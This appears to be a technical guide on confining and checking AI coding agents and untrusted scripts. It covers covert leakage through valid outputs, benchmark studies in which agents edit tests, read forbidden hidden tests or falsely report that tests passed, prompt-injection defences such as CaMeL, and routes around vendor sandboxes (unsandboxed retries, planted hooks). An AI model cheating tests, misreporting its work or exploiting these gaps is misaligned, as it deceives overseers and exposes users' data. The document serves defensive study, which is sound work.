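Sandlock can't undo network activity. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the host commits the script's work. That could work for an upload, but not for downloading exchange rates, because the script needs the reply before it can continue.

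GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes an automated job that searches the agent's output for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code before GitHub applies any of it. In one mode, the response to a warning depends on how easily people can review the result: GitHub posts a suspicious comment with a prominent caution, turns a direct change to a branch into a proposal that someone can review, and cancels a request to merge code. Without a warning, some changes may go through with no human review, because owners can configure GitHub to merge code automatically.

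### How much can a valid summary leak?

If the company automatically sends the summary back to whoever supplied the spreadsheet, a malicious script could leak part of a secret without breaking any rule, by choosing a particular valid summary to stand for that part. The number of valid summaries limits how much the script can leak in one run. Two possible summaries allow one bit, and each doubling adds another.

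| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 4 | 2 |
| Late orders | 1,001 | 9.97 |
| Note of 200 characters | 64 for each character | 1,200 |
| Total | | About 1,212 |

That is about 151 bytes, enough for nine 128-bit keys. Almost all of it comes from the note. Without the note, there are only 4 × 1,001 = 4,004 valid summaries, so each one carries about 12 bits. Leaking the 20 MB spreadsheet would take about 132,000 runs with the note and 13 million without it.

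The chart can carry far more data than either. An 800 by 600 pixel image with 24-bit colour holds 11.5 million bits, so 14 charts could contain the whole spreadsheet. If the script instead returned twelve monthly totals between 0 and 1,000 and the host drew the chart, those totals would carry about 120 bits.

A script could still leak a short secret through the label and the number alone. At about 12 bits a run, it could send a 128-bit key in 11 runs. Rounding the number of late orders to the nearest 50 leaves 21 possible numbers and 84 valid summaries, or 6.4 bits a run, so sending the key would take 21 runs. Rounding also gives the employee a less precise figure. Rejections can carry information too, so the host should give outsiders the same brief message whatever the reason.

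The company could also limit how many spreadsheets it processes for each sender, but the limit has to be well below 11. After ten runs, the attacker would be missing only about 8 bits of the key and could try the roughly 320 remaining possibilities. After five runs, about 68 bits would still be missing, far too many to guess by trying keys against an online service. Replacing the key after every fifth run would make the attacker start again.

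## How can output be checked for truth as well as form?

Suppose the stranger's script returns a summary with the trend "rising" and 12 late orders, although the spreadsheet contains 480. The host's parser accepts the summary because "rising" is a permitted label and 12 lies between 0 and 1,000. The company may then rely on the false number and promise customers faster deliveries.

Output can have four separate properties, and a check for one of them doesn't establish the next.

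| Property | How the host can establish it for the summary | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | Parse it into the three expected fields | A permitted value may harm a particular consumer |
| Safe to process | Use a format without code and encode text for its destination | The summary may come from another program |
| Produced by the expected program | Verify a digital signature | The program may be faulty or malicious |
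| True | Compare the number with the spreadsheet | Claims that the host did not compare |

A digital signature is a value computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. A signature from the host can show which run produced the summary, but not whether the numbers in it are true.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) kept a signed log of everything that coding agents did in a sandbox. In 5 of 40 runs in one experiment, the agent reported that its tests had passed when it had not yet run them. The log recorded both the false claims and the test results that contradicted them, and the agent later corrected all five. The signatures made the evidence reliable, but someone still had to compare each claim with the result.

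### Checks that cost less than the work

The host can check some facts by redoing the work with trusted code. Counting late orders takes a line or two of code, so a company that needs this number every month should compute it itself. For harder work, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

One check that takes little work is to redo a random sample. Suppose the script reads 10,000 delivery notes and labels each order late or on time, and an employee rechecks 300 of them. If 1% of the labels are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If the attacker changed a single label, the chance is only 3%. Sampling therefore protects a total better than any one customer's record. The host has to choose the sample after the script finishes, or the script could label only those orders correctly.

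The host can test other answers against the property that defines them. For example, it can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, which is far easier than finding them. Sometimes this kind of test confirms only part of a claim. If the script lists the rows of 12 late orders, the host can look up those rows and confirm that at least 12 orders were late, but it has to read the rest of the spreadsheet to learn that the script left out 468 others.

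A producer can also supply evidence that makes its claim easy to check. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, did this for packet filters, the small programs for which BPF was designed. The kernel normally interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. Their alternative, proof-carrying code, moves the checking to the moment before the code first runs:

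1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy. For example, a filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area.
2. An untrusted producer writes a filter in machine code and constructs a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel receives the code and the proof together. From the code, it works out the exact statement that needs proving, such as that every address the filter reads lies inside the permitted areas.
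4. A small trusted checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from published rules and that the proof ends in that statement.
5. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the filter at full speed with no further checks.

The kernel doesn't have to trust the producer or the software that found the proof. If an attacker changes the code, the statement to be proved normally changes too, and the old proof no longer works. If the attacker supplies a valid new proof, the changed filter still satisfies the policy. The code doesn't need a signature, and the checker took about five pages of C.

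Necula and Lee's software needed 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof for a filter. Checking the proofs of their four filters took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds, at least 2,000 times faster than finding them. The filters ran about ten times as fast as interpreted ones. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic on the network they measured.

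Finding the proofs was the hard part, and it can't be fully automated in general. An agent could search for proofs inside the sandbox, because the checker rejects invalid ones. But a proof covers only what the policy states, so a filter can obey every rule about memory and still select the wrong packets. To prove that a script counts late orders correctly, the company would first have to define "late" precisely, including how to treat public holidays.

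| Task | Cheap check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a number | Multiply the factors | Whether the factors are prime, which needs its own test |
| Plan deliveries | Confirm that the plan meets every constraint | Whether a cheaper plan exists |
| Label many records | Recheck a random sample | A few false labels |
| Write a short program | Check a formal proof | Anything the policy omits |
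| Explain why sales fell | None | Whether the explanation is right |

### Grading code outside its reach

Software tests compare a program's answers with expected ones, but they are reliable only if the code under test can't read the expected answers, change the tests or write the result. Many benchmarks for coding agents don't meet this condition. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated auditor that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving their tasks.

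Their own framework, SplitBench, separates running the tests from judging the results. In one task, an agent has to extend a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". SplitBench grades the work as follows:

1. After the agent has stopped, trusted software collects the files it changed, from listed directories only, and copies them into a fresh environment with no network access.
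2. A grader outside that environment sends in the expression to evaluate, but not the expected answer.
3. The agent's code evaluates the expression, and the environment returns a value.
4. The grader checks the value's format and size, then compares it with "ace".

A false report that the tests passed has no effect, because the grader checks only the returned values. Even code that takes over the whole test environment still has to return "ace", and it can't copy that value from anywhere in the environment. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) also separates the stages in time by halting the agent's container before the evaluation environment starts.

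Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The new graders agreed with the originals on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. The agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, while SplitBench accepted none.

A stronger test gave an attacking model all the grading code but not the hidden answers. Of the 168 attempts it completed, 42 passed without solving the task. None exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, and 33 of them passed because the original tests were too loose. One test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the agent's file. Once someone notices that gap, a parser that accepts exactly one number would close it.

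In 87 of the 112 tasks converted from one benchmark, SplitBench relies on the test program's own report of whether older features still work, because converting thousands of such tests would take a lot of effort. The code being tested could forge those reports, but not the results for the new feature. SplitBench can't grade some tasks at all, such as those that set a speed target or require a running service.

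### How often agents cheat on tests

Code may corrupt its own test results without any outside attacker, because a model may take a shortcut to finish a task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens, using tasks from two coding benchmarks with the tests changed to contradict the written instructions. Some tasks had one wrong expected value, and others had two tests that required different answers to the same question. The models were told to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so every pass counted as cheating.

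The models cheated much more on changes to large software projects than on single functions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the project tasks with one wrong value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent single-function tasks. On projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating on the project tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped the models from altering the tests, though other kinds of cheating continued. This helped most with models such as Opus 4.1 that had mainly cheated by changing tests. A developer can get most of the benefits of both visible and hidden tests by giving the agent some tests and keeping others for grading.

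Letting the models stop and ask a person for help also reduced cheating for some of them. On the contradictory project tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less.

These rates are approximate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the benchmark's own changes had broken the test files in 54 of 348 project tasks with one wrong value and 66 of 348 with contradictory tests. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that inconsistent tests can lead a model to repair the test and openly report the change, which is not really cheating.

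Ghosh repeated the single-function half of ImpossibleBench with newer models. After the agent's container stopped, trusted software copied the agent's files and ran the original, correct tests on the copy in containers the agent never saw.

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

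Adding the sentence "This session is recorded." to the instructions reduced Sonnet's cheating from 22 to 6 of the same 60 tasks, and a sentence forbidding cheating reduced it to 1. Sonnet's results on tasks that could be solved barely changed.

CheatBench tests agents on tasks where honest work is possible but difficult. Averaged across ten kinds of task, the cheating rates of nine recent agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On software engineering tasks, three agents never cheated and the worst cheated 68% of the time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) left hidden tests where agents could read them. In one setting, GPT-5.6 Sol read them in 30 of 87 tasks, but it read them in none of 88 when told not to read their directory. At least two other models used the files despite being forbidden to.

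Instructions are therefore worth including, since they add almost no overhead. They can't replace separate grading, because they have no effect on a malicious script that is already running.

### Text that goes back to a language model

No check reliably removes injected instructions from text that a language model will read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends assuming that injections will succeed and ensuring that untrusted text, once a model has read it, cannot trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that work towards this goal.

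| Design | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It cannot adapt to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | An injection can still change the text of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | A document can still misrepresent itself |
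| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and a model with tools handles the answers without seeing them | The answers may be false |
| Code, then execute | The model first writes a complete program for the task | The program may process false data |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The reply may miss details of the request |

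Fixed types make several of these designs safer. In the spreadsheet case, the model could receive only the trend label and the number of late orders. An attacker could still supply a false label, such as "falling", but not an instruction to email the figures. The employee would miss any finding that doesn't fit the two fields, such as a duplicated invoice.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model design with records of where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to analyse the sales file and email the trend to the employee, the program might be:

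```
result = run_analysis("sales.xlsx")
trend  = ask_quarantined_model("Which way are sales going?", result,
                               one of: rising, steady, falling, unclear)
send_email(to = "employee@company.example", text = trend)
```

An interpreter runs the program. The quarantined model reads the result, but it has no tools and can only supply a value for `trend`. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and tracks which values depend on others. Before each tool call, a policy checks these two labels and allows or refuses it.

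Here, `trend` comes from the sandbox and only company staff may read it, so the policy allows an email to the employee. An instruction hidden in the result can't add a second email, because the program was complete before any model read the result. If the user had asked the agent to email the trend to an address in the spreadsheet, that address would have come from an untrusted source, and the policy could refuse to use it.

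Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on systems in which a main agent gives work to several others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent put untrusted text into a message to another. The second agent's privileged model treated the whole message as its user's request, so it trusted the attacker's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data separately and made the interpreter refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output, after which no attack succeeded.

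The cost in usefulness varies widely between studies.

- On 112 industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.
- *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same result.
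- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on, because the policies made many tasks impossible.

Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched the policies off, which probably explains part of the difference. They also described the format of every tool's results in advance, because the privileged model has to write its program without seeing any of those results. CaMeL is also expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

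These drawbacks are easy to accept for a fixed monthly report, because the program hardly changes. But a coding agent has to read unfamiliar code and decide what to do next based on it, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving such an agent only strict descriptions of outside code, for example with function names of at most 30 characters. The agent would then lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. None of these designs ensures that the data is true. CaMeL can record that the number 12 came from the stranger's script, but not that the right number was 480.

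### Reviewing generated code

A human reviewer can read generated code before it runs outside the sandbox, and knows things that may not be in the code, such as what the company means by a late order. But reviewers tire, just as users tire of approval prompts, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour can be hard to see. For instance, the only harmful part of a change may be the name of a malicious package, which the user later installs to make the code work.

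Models can review every change without getting tired, but their success depends heavily on the task. Zhong and colleagues, and later Ghosh, gave reviewers records of agents that must have cheated, since their tasks were impossible.

| Reviewer | Kind of task | Cheating caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Single functions | 86–89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Large projects | 42–50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Large projects | 57–65% |
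| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Single functions | 55 of 55 |
| Fixed rules, no model | Single functions | 27 of 55 |

Sonnet 5.5's perfect score is encouraging, but the cheating in Ghosh's study was obvious and the programs were short. On large projects, the older models sometimes accepted the agent's plausible excuse for code that contradicted its instructions. Having the reviewer compare the code with the instructions before reading the agent's explanation would probably help.

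Fixed rules and models also detect different things. Sonnet 5.5 identified what the code was for, which the rules often missed. In a later experiment, the kernel's count of network packets revealed a connection attempt that the reviewing model had missed. Both the model and the rules flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, so false alarms were rare.

Asking the agent can also help. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the cheating in all 55 cases. Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of 52 cases before being asked. An agent under an attacker's control may not answer honestly.

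Converting benchmarks to SplitBench is a more complex example. One model wrote each conversion, and a second model reviewed it repeatedly until approving it. The reviewer raised problems in 173 of 180 conversions, including security problems in 67, but it still approved two serious mistakes. One of them left the expected answer in a comment in the grader's code. Houlamy and colleagues believe that a careful human reader would have noticed both mistakes, and they recommend human review of each conversion unless someone tests the converted tasks by attacking them.

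A reviewing model reads text that an attacker may have written, so it is also open to injection. It should have no tools, and its verdict should be one of a few fixed values. Its approval alone shouldn't give the code access to anything valuable.

In the spreadsheet case, the company's review could also test the reusable script by running it on several past months whose totals the company already knows, without giving the script those totals. Any wrong total would be a reason to reject the script. Even if it gets them all right, it could still fail on other months, so the employee should still run it in a sandbox next month.

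## Which of these limits do coding agents apply?

A newly installed coding agent applies its vendor's default limits. The table compares three agents that run on the developer's own computer: Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, but its documentation still uses the old name. The vendors published this documentation between May and November 2026, and such settings change often.

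| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands | Commands the agent starts | Shell commands, where possible |
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode |
| Seccomp filter on Linux | Optional, blocks local sockets | Yes | Yes |
| Network in the sandbox | Asks about each new domain | Off | Nearly 100 domains open |
| Protected paths | Agent, editor and Git settings | Agent settings and all Git data | Agent, editor and Git settings |
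| If the sandbox cannot start | Runs commands without it | Refuses on macOS, tries fallbacks on Linux | Asks before running commands |

On Linux, Anthropic uses bubblewrap, a tool that starts a command with a restricted view of the computer's files and no direct network connection. The seccomp filter is a separate package that stops commands from using local sockets. It matters most on Windows machines that run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. WSL2 starts Windows programs by sending Windows a request through a local socket, so without the filter a sandboxed command can start a program outside the sandbox.

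Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If a user turns on network access, it is unrestricted unless they separately turn on a proxy. In the cloud version of Codex, setup can use the network and the user's secrets. Codex then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and goes offline unless the user has allowed internet access.

Cursor's default list of allowed domains covers package registries and other common development sites. *Run Modes* shows that it includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and every subdomain of `googleapis.com`. Anyone can open an account on these services, so the default list leaves a way to send data out.

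GitHub's Copilot has looser defaults. GitHub (2026) released a local sandbox for it in June as a public preview. The sandbox covers only shell commands, and users have to turn it on. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, it allows outbound connections by default.

### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside its sandbox and follow separate permission rules. A sandbox rule that hides a key from shell commands doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of permitted domains doesn't limit the web tool. An attacker whose instructions reach the model can try both these tools and a script, so the user needs both sandbox rules and permission rules. Hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access.

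Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox program, which also confines the file tools, hooks and tool servers. But Claude Code needs write access to its own configuration directory. Unless the user protects the sensitive files there, a hijacked session could add a hook that runs without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally.

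Claude Code and Cursor also let sandboxed commands read almost the whole disk by default. In October 2026, Cursor added a mode that limits reading to the workspace, anything on an approved list and the system files that common tools need. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example profile with a similar restriction for Codex, which suggests that Codex doesn't restrict reading this way by default.

### Which files each product protects

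All three products protect files that could run code or change the agent's permissions, but their lists differ.

| In the workspace | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git hooks and configuration | Protected | Protected, with all other Git data | Protected |
| The agent's own settings | Protected | Protected if the directory exists | Protected, except some subdirectories |
| VS Code settings | Protected | Not listed | Protected |
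| Another agent's settings | Not listed | Not listed | Protects some of Claude Code's |
| Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Claude Code's list shows how hard it is to anticipate every dangerous file. Git treats a directory as a repository if it contains entries named `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs`. It then reads the directory's settings, which can name programs to run. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from creating these entries at the top of the workspace. On Linux, it deletes any that appear while a command is running.

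Claude Code also protects settings files that don't exist yet. On Linux, it puts an empty read-only file where each missing file would be while a command runs, then removes it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the empty files remain and can stop Claude Code from saving the user's later choices. Codex protects its `.codex` and `.agents` directories when they exist, but it is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether a script could create one in a project that lacks it.

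Protecting more files interferes with more ordinary work. Codex makes the whole `.git` directory read-only, so an agent can't commit its changes without leaving the sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor protect only the dangerous parts of it. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists the agent's rules, commands and skills as writable, presumably so that users can ask the agent to improve them. A malicious script could also change them and so influence later sessions.

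Codex's list doesn't include Claude Code's settings, so if developers use both agents on the same project, a script in Codex's sandbox might add a hook that Claude Code later runs with full access.

### When the sandbox fails or blocks a command

If its sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default, although its permission rules still apply. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit instead. The sandbox can fail to start if, for example, Bubblewrap is missing. Ubuntu 24.04 also stops Bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs unless an administrator adds a security profile.

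On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux, if bubblewrap is missing, it warns the user at startup and tries a bundled copy, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. It can also fall back to Landlock, and it refuses some policies that Landlock can't enforce. Cursor asks the user before running commands if the Linux kernel is unsuitable, according to Cursor's *Terminal*. Refusing is the safest response, because users who have turned on a sandbox may approve commands more readily, believing that it works.

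A sandbox can block a legitimate command, and Claude may then ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In the default permission mode the user has to approve this, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the unsandboxed retry. Someone who allowed every `curl` command, expecting the sandbox to limit its connections, would see no prompt before the command ran outside the sandbox. Cursor uses a small language model as a classifier to review such retries. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to mislead it.

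Users can also exempt commands from the sandbox in advance. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who need it often have to exempt it. Anthropic warns that Claude could then write a Docker configuration file and run it with the user's full access. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops the retries but not the exemptions.

### How the defaults compare with NVIDIA's requirements

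NVIDIA's security team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents. The table's entries for Claude Code apply when the user has turned its sandbox on. With the sandbox off, the operating system enforces none of the three.

| Required control | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block connections except to known-good destinations | Met while prompts are on | Met | Partly met |
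| Block writes outside the workspace | Met, except temporary files | Met, except temporary files | Met, except temporary files |
| Block all changes to configuration files | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

These ratings apply only to sandboxed commands. Claude Code meets the network requirement because its list of allowed domains starts empty and the user approves each addition. If the user chooses the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code allows every domain not explicitly denied, unless another setting locks the list. Cursor's list is too broad to count as known-good destinations.

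None of the products fully meets NVIDIA's requirement on configuration files. The requirement covers instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, because an attacker can use them to influence the agent for a long time. It also rules out letting users approve changes to configuration files, but Claude Code can offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the user could then bypass the protection with one click.

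NVIDIA also recommends controls that the default local sandboxes mostly lack, such as blocking reads outside the workspace and giving the sandbox its own kernel. A team could come much closer to meeting these recommendations by running Claude Code in a virtual machine and turning on Claude Code's own sandbox inside it. The team could also install the seccomp filter, forbid unsandboxed retries, lock the list of domains and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable.

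### Why vendors choose looser defaults

Vendors mainly want to avoid interrupting developers. OpenAI says its sandbox reduces approval fatigue by letting Codex do routine work without asking, and Anthropic's 84% cut in permission prompts suggests the same aim. Reducing interruptions is a strong argument for having a sandbox, and it also favours turning it on by default.

Compatibility is probably the better explanation for leaving the sandbox off. Most database clients ignore proxy settings, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to a permitted server. Some command-line tools fail in it on macOS, and it doesn't support native Windows. A developer whose first command fails may turn the sandbox off for good. Zed, which makes another code editor, explains its own compromise by pointing out that a sandbox doesn't protect users who have disabled it.

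The same reasoning leads to broad default permissions. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* says Copilot's default policy lets the agent install packages, push branches and propose changes, because developers commonly need to do these things. The agent can also use these permissions if it follows an injected instruction.

OpenAI's setup suggests that a company can be stricter than most defaults without stopping work. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that administrators forbid employees to run Codex with full access. Codex can contact a few approved domains and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI still lets some commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including `kubectl get`, which reads information from a cluster of servers. That rule would also match a request for passwords stored in the cluster, so its safety depends on what the employee's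 account can read.

### CompGuard's stricter design

A coding agent usually keeps the same permissions throughout a session, so it can read a secret with one tool and send it out with another. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, present a defence called CompGuard against attacks that combine harmless tools in this way. It works as follows:

1. Each tool declares in advance which files, network domains and environment variables it needs.
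2. When the agent uses a tool, a supervisor starts a new process with only those permissions. Landlock limits its files, and a seccomp filter blocks UDP and raw sockets. Its TCP connections must go through a local proxy.
3. The supervisor records which files and values come from secrets. If a tool prints a secret, the supervisor removes it before the model reads the output.
4. Before data leaves, the supervisor checks that the user asked for an external report, that the data contains nothing derived from a secret, and that the tool declared the destination.
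5. When the tool finishes, the supervisor kills its processes and withdraws its permissions before the next tool starts.

A person must separately approve changes to Git hooks and to the configuration of automated builds.

Shah and Kathrotia tested CompGuard on 280 main attack tasks with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also tested a version that checked only the text of commands and left out the kernel's limits.

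| Protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 79.6% |
| Checks on command text | 66.9% |
| Full CompGuard | 0.8% |

The remaining 0.8% comes from two runs that left traces. One sent 18 bytes of a test secret to a server on the same machine before CompGuard killed it. The other briefly changed a settings file in the workspace. Shah and Kathrotia also report a block rate of 100%, because CompGuard stopped both attacks, but the 0.8% is more informative when an attacker could use part of a secret.

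The agent completed 98 of 100 harmless development tasks with CompGuard and 91 without it. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the improvement to early refusals, which kept the agent from wasting its limited number of steps. CompGuard wrongly blocked two tasks because they handled certificates that looked like secret keys. An earlier approach, which treated every file containing a secret as entirely secret, had a false-alarm rate of 10%. CompGuard's checks added about 61 microseconds to each tool call, plus roughly 2 milliseconds to start the process.

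These results are good evidence that short-lived permissions and tracking of secrets can stop this kind of attack with few drawbacks. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who studies CompGuard first, because the researchers ran the same attack tasks with and without the defence. The tools tested were harmless programs with known needs, whereas the stranger in the spreadsheet case controls the script. The kernel's limits would still confine that script, but CompGuard detects secrets partly by names such as `PASSWORD` and by how random they look. It probably wouldn't treat ordinary sales figures as secret unless someone labelled them.

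CompGuard's proxy also doesn't decrypt traffic, which leaves the usual gap at shared hosting services.

### The spreadsheet attacker against a full configuration

The company in the spreadsheet case can be stricter than a coding agent's vendor, because its agent does only one job. Suppose it uses this configuration:

1. The model has a single tool, which runs a Python script in the sandbox.
2. Each job gets a new microVM with no network card, on a server that no other customer uses.
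3. A separate process fetches the spreadsheet and the day's exchange rates, copies them in and exits. No credentials enter the microVM.
4. A launcher loads the libraries and opens the files, then installs an allowlist that includes neither `socket` nor `connect`.
5. The microVM has 1 GB of memory, one processor core and 200 MB of storage. The host stops it after 120 seconds.
6. The host accepts a trend label, the number of late orders, twelve monthly totals and the reusable script, each with a size limit. It draws the chart itself.

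The hidden instructions reach the model before any of these limits apply to the script, so the model may write the code the stranger wants. But it can't email the figures because it has no email tool.

The filter blocks the unusual system calls that the script would need to exploit most kernel flaws, including those in networking code. A flaw behind a permitted call such as `read` or `mmap` could still let an attacker take control of the guest kernel and remove the filter. To escape the microVM, the attacker would then need another flaw, either in the program that runs it or in the host's kernel. The host receives the results as a stream of bytes rather than on a disk, because a hostile guest kernel could corrupt a disk to attack whatever program opened it.

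**Sending data out.** The missing network card stops direct connections and DNS lookups, even if the stranger controls the guest kernel. The stranger can't receive a timing signal either, because no other customers use the server. The script could still hide sales figures in the reusable script, and the employee would leak them by sharing it later. The model has also read the spreadsheet and could put figures into a web address in its reply, so the host shows the reply as plain text, without loading images or creating links.

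**Using a service or credential.** The script finds no keys, and it has no route to the company's database or to the cloud service that issues temporary keys. It can still use any secret in the spreadsheet itself, such as a password someone typed into a cell.

A script that exhausts resources, through an endless loop or by filling the disk, affects only its own microVM, which the host stops after two minutes. The employee gets no analysis from that run. The stranger could also send hundreds of spreadsheets to keep the server busy, so the company needs to limit jobs per sender.

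To avoid passing on harmful output, the host's parser rejects anything except the expected label and numbers, and trusted code recounts the late orders and recalculates the totals. The trend label may still mislead if the company hasn't defined "rising".

The reusable script is harder to deal with. A reviewer reads it, and the company tests it on past months with known totals. Next month, it runs in a new microVM with the same limits, so any hidden malicious code again has no network access or keys. Those limits don't apply if the employee runs the script on an office computer instead.

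A coding agent can use only part of this configuration. It may need a package registry, which requires a network connection through a proxy. It also returns build scripts and tests that a developer has to run, preferably in another sandbox.
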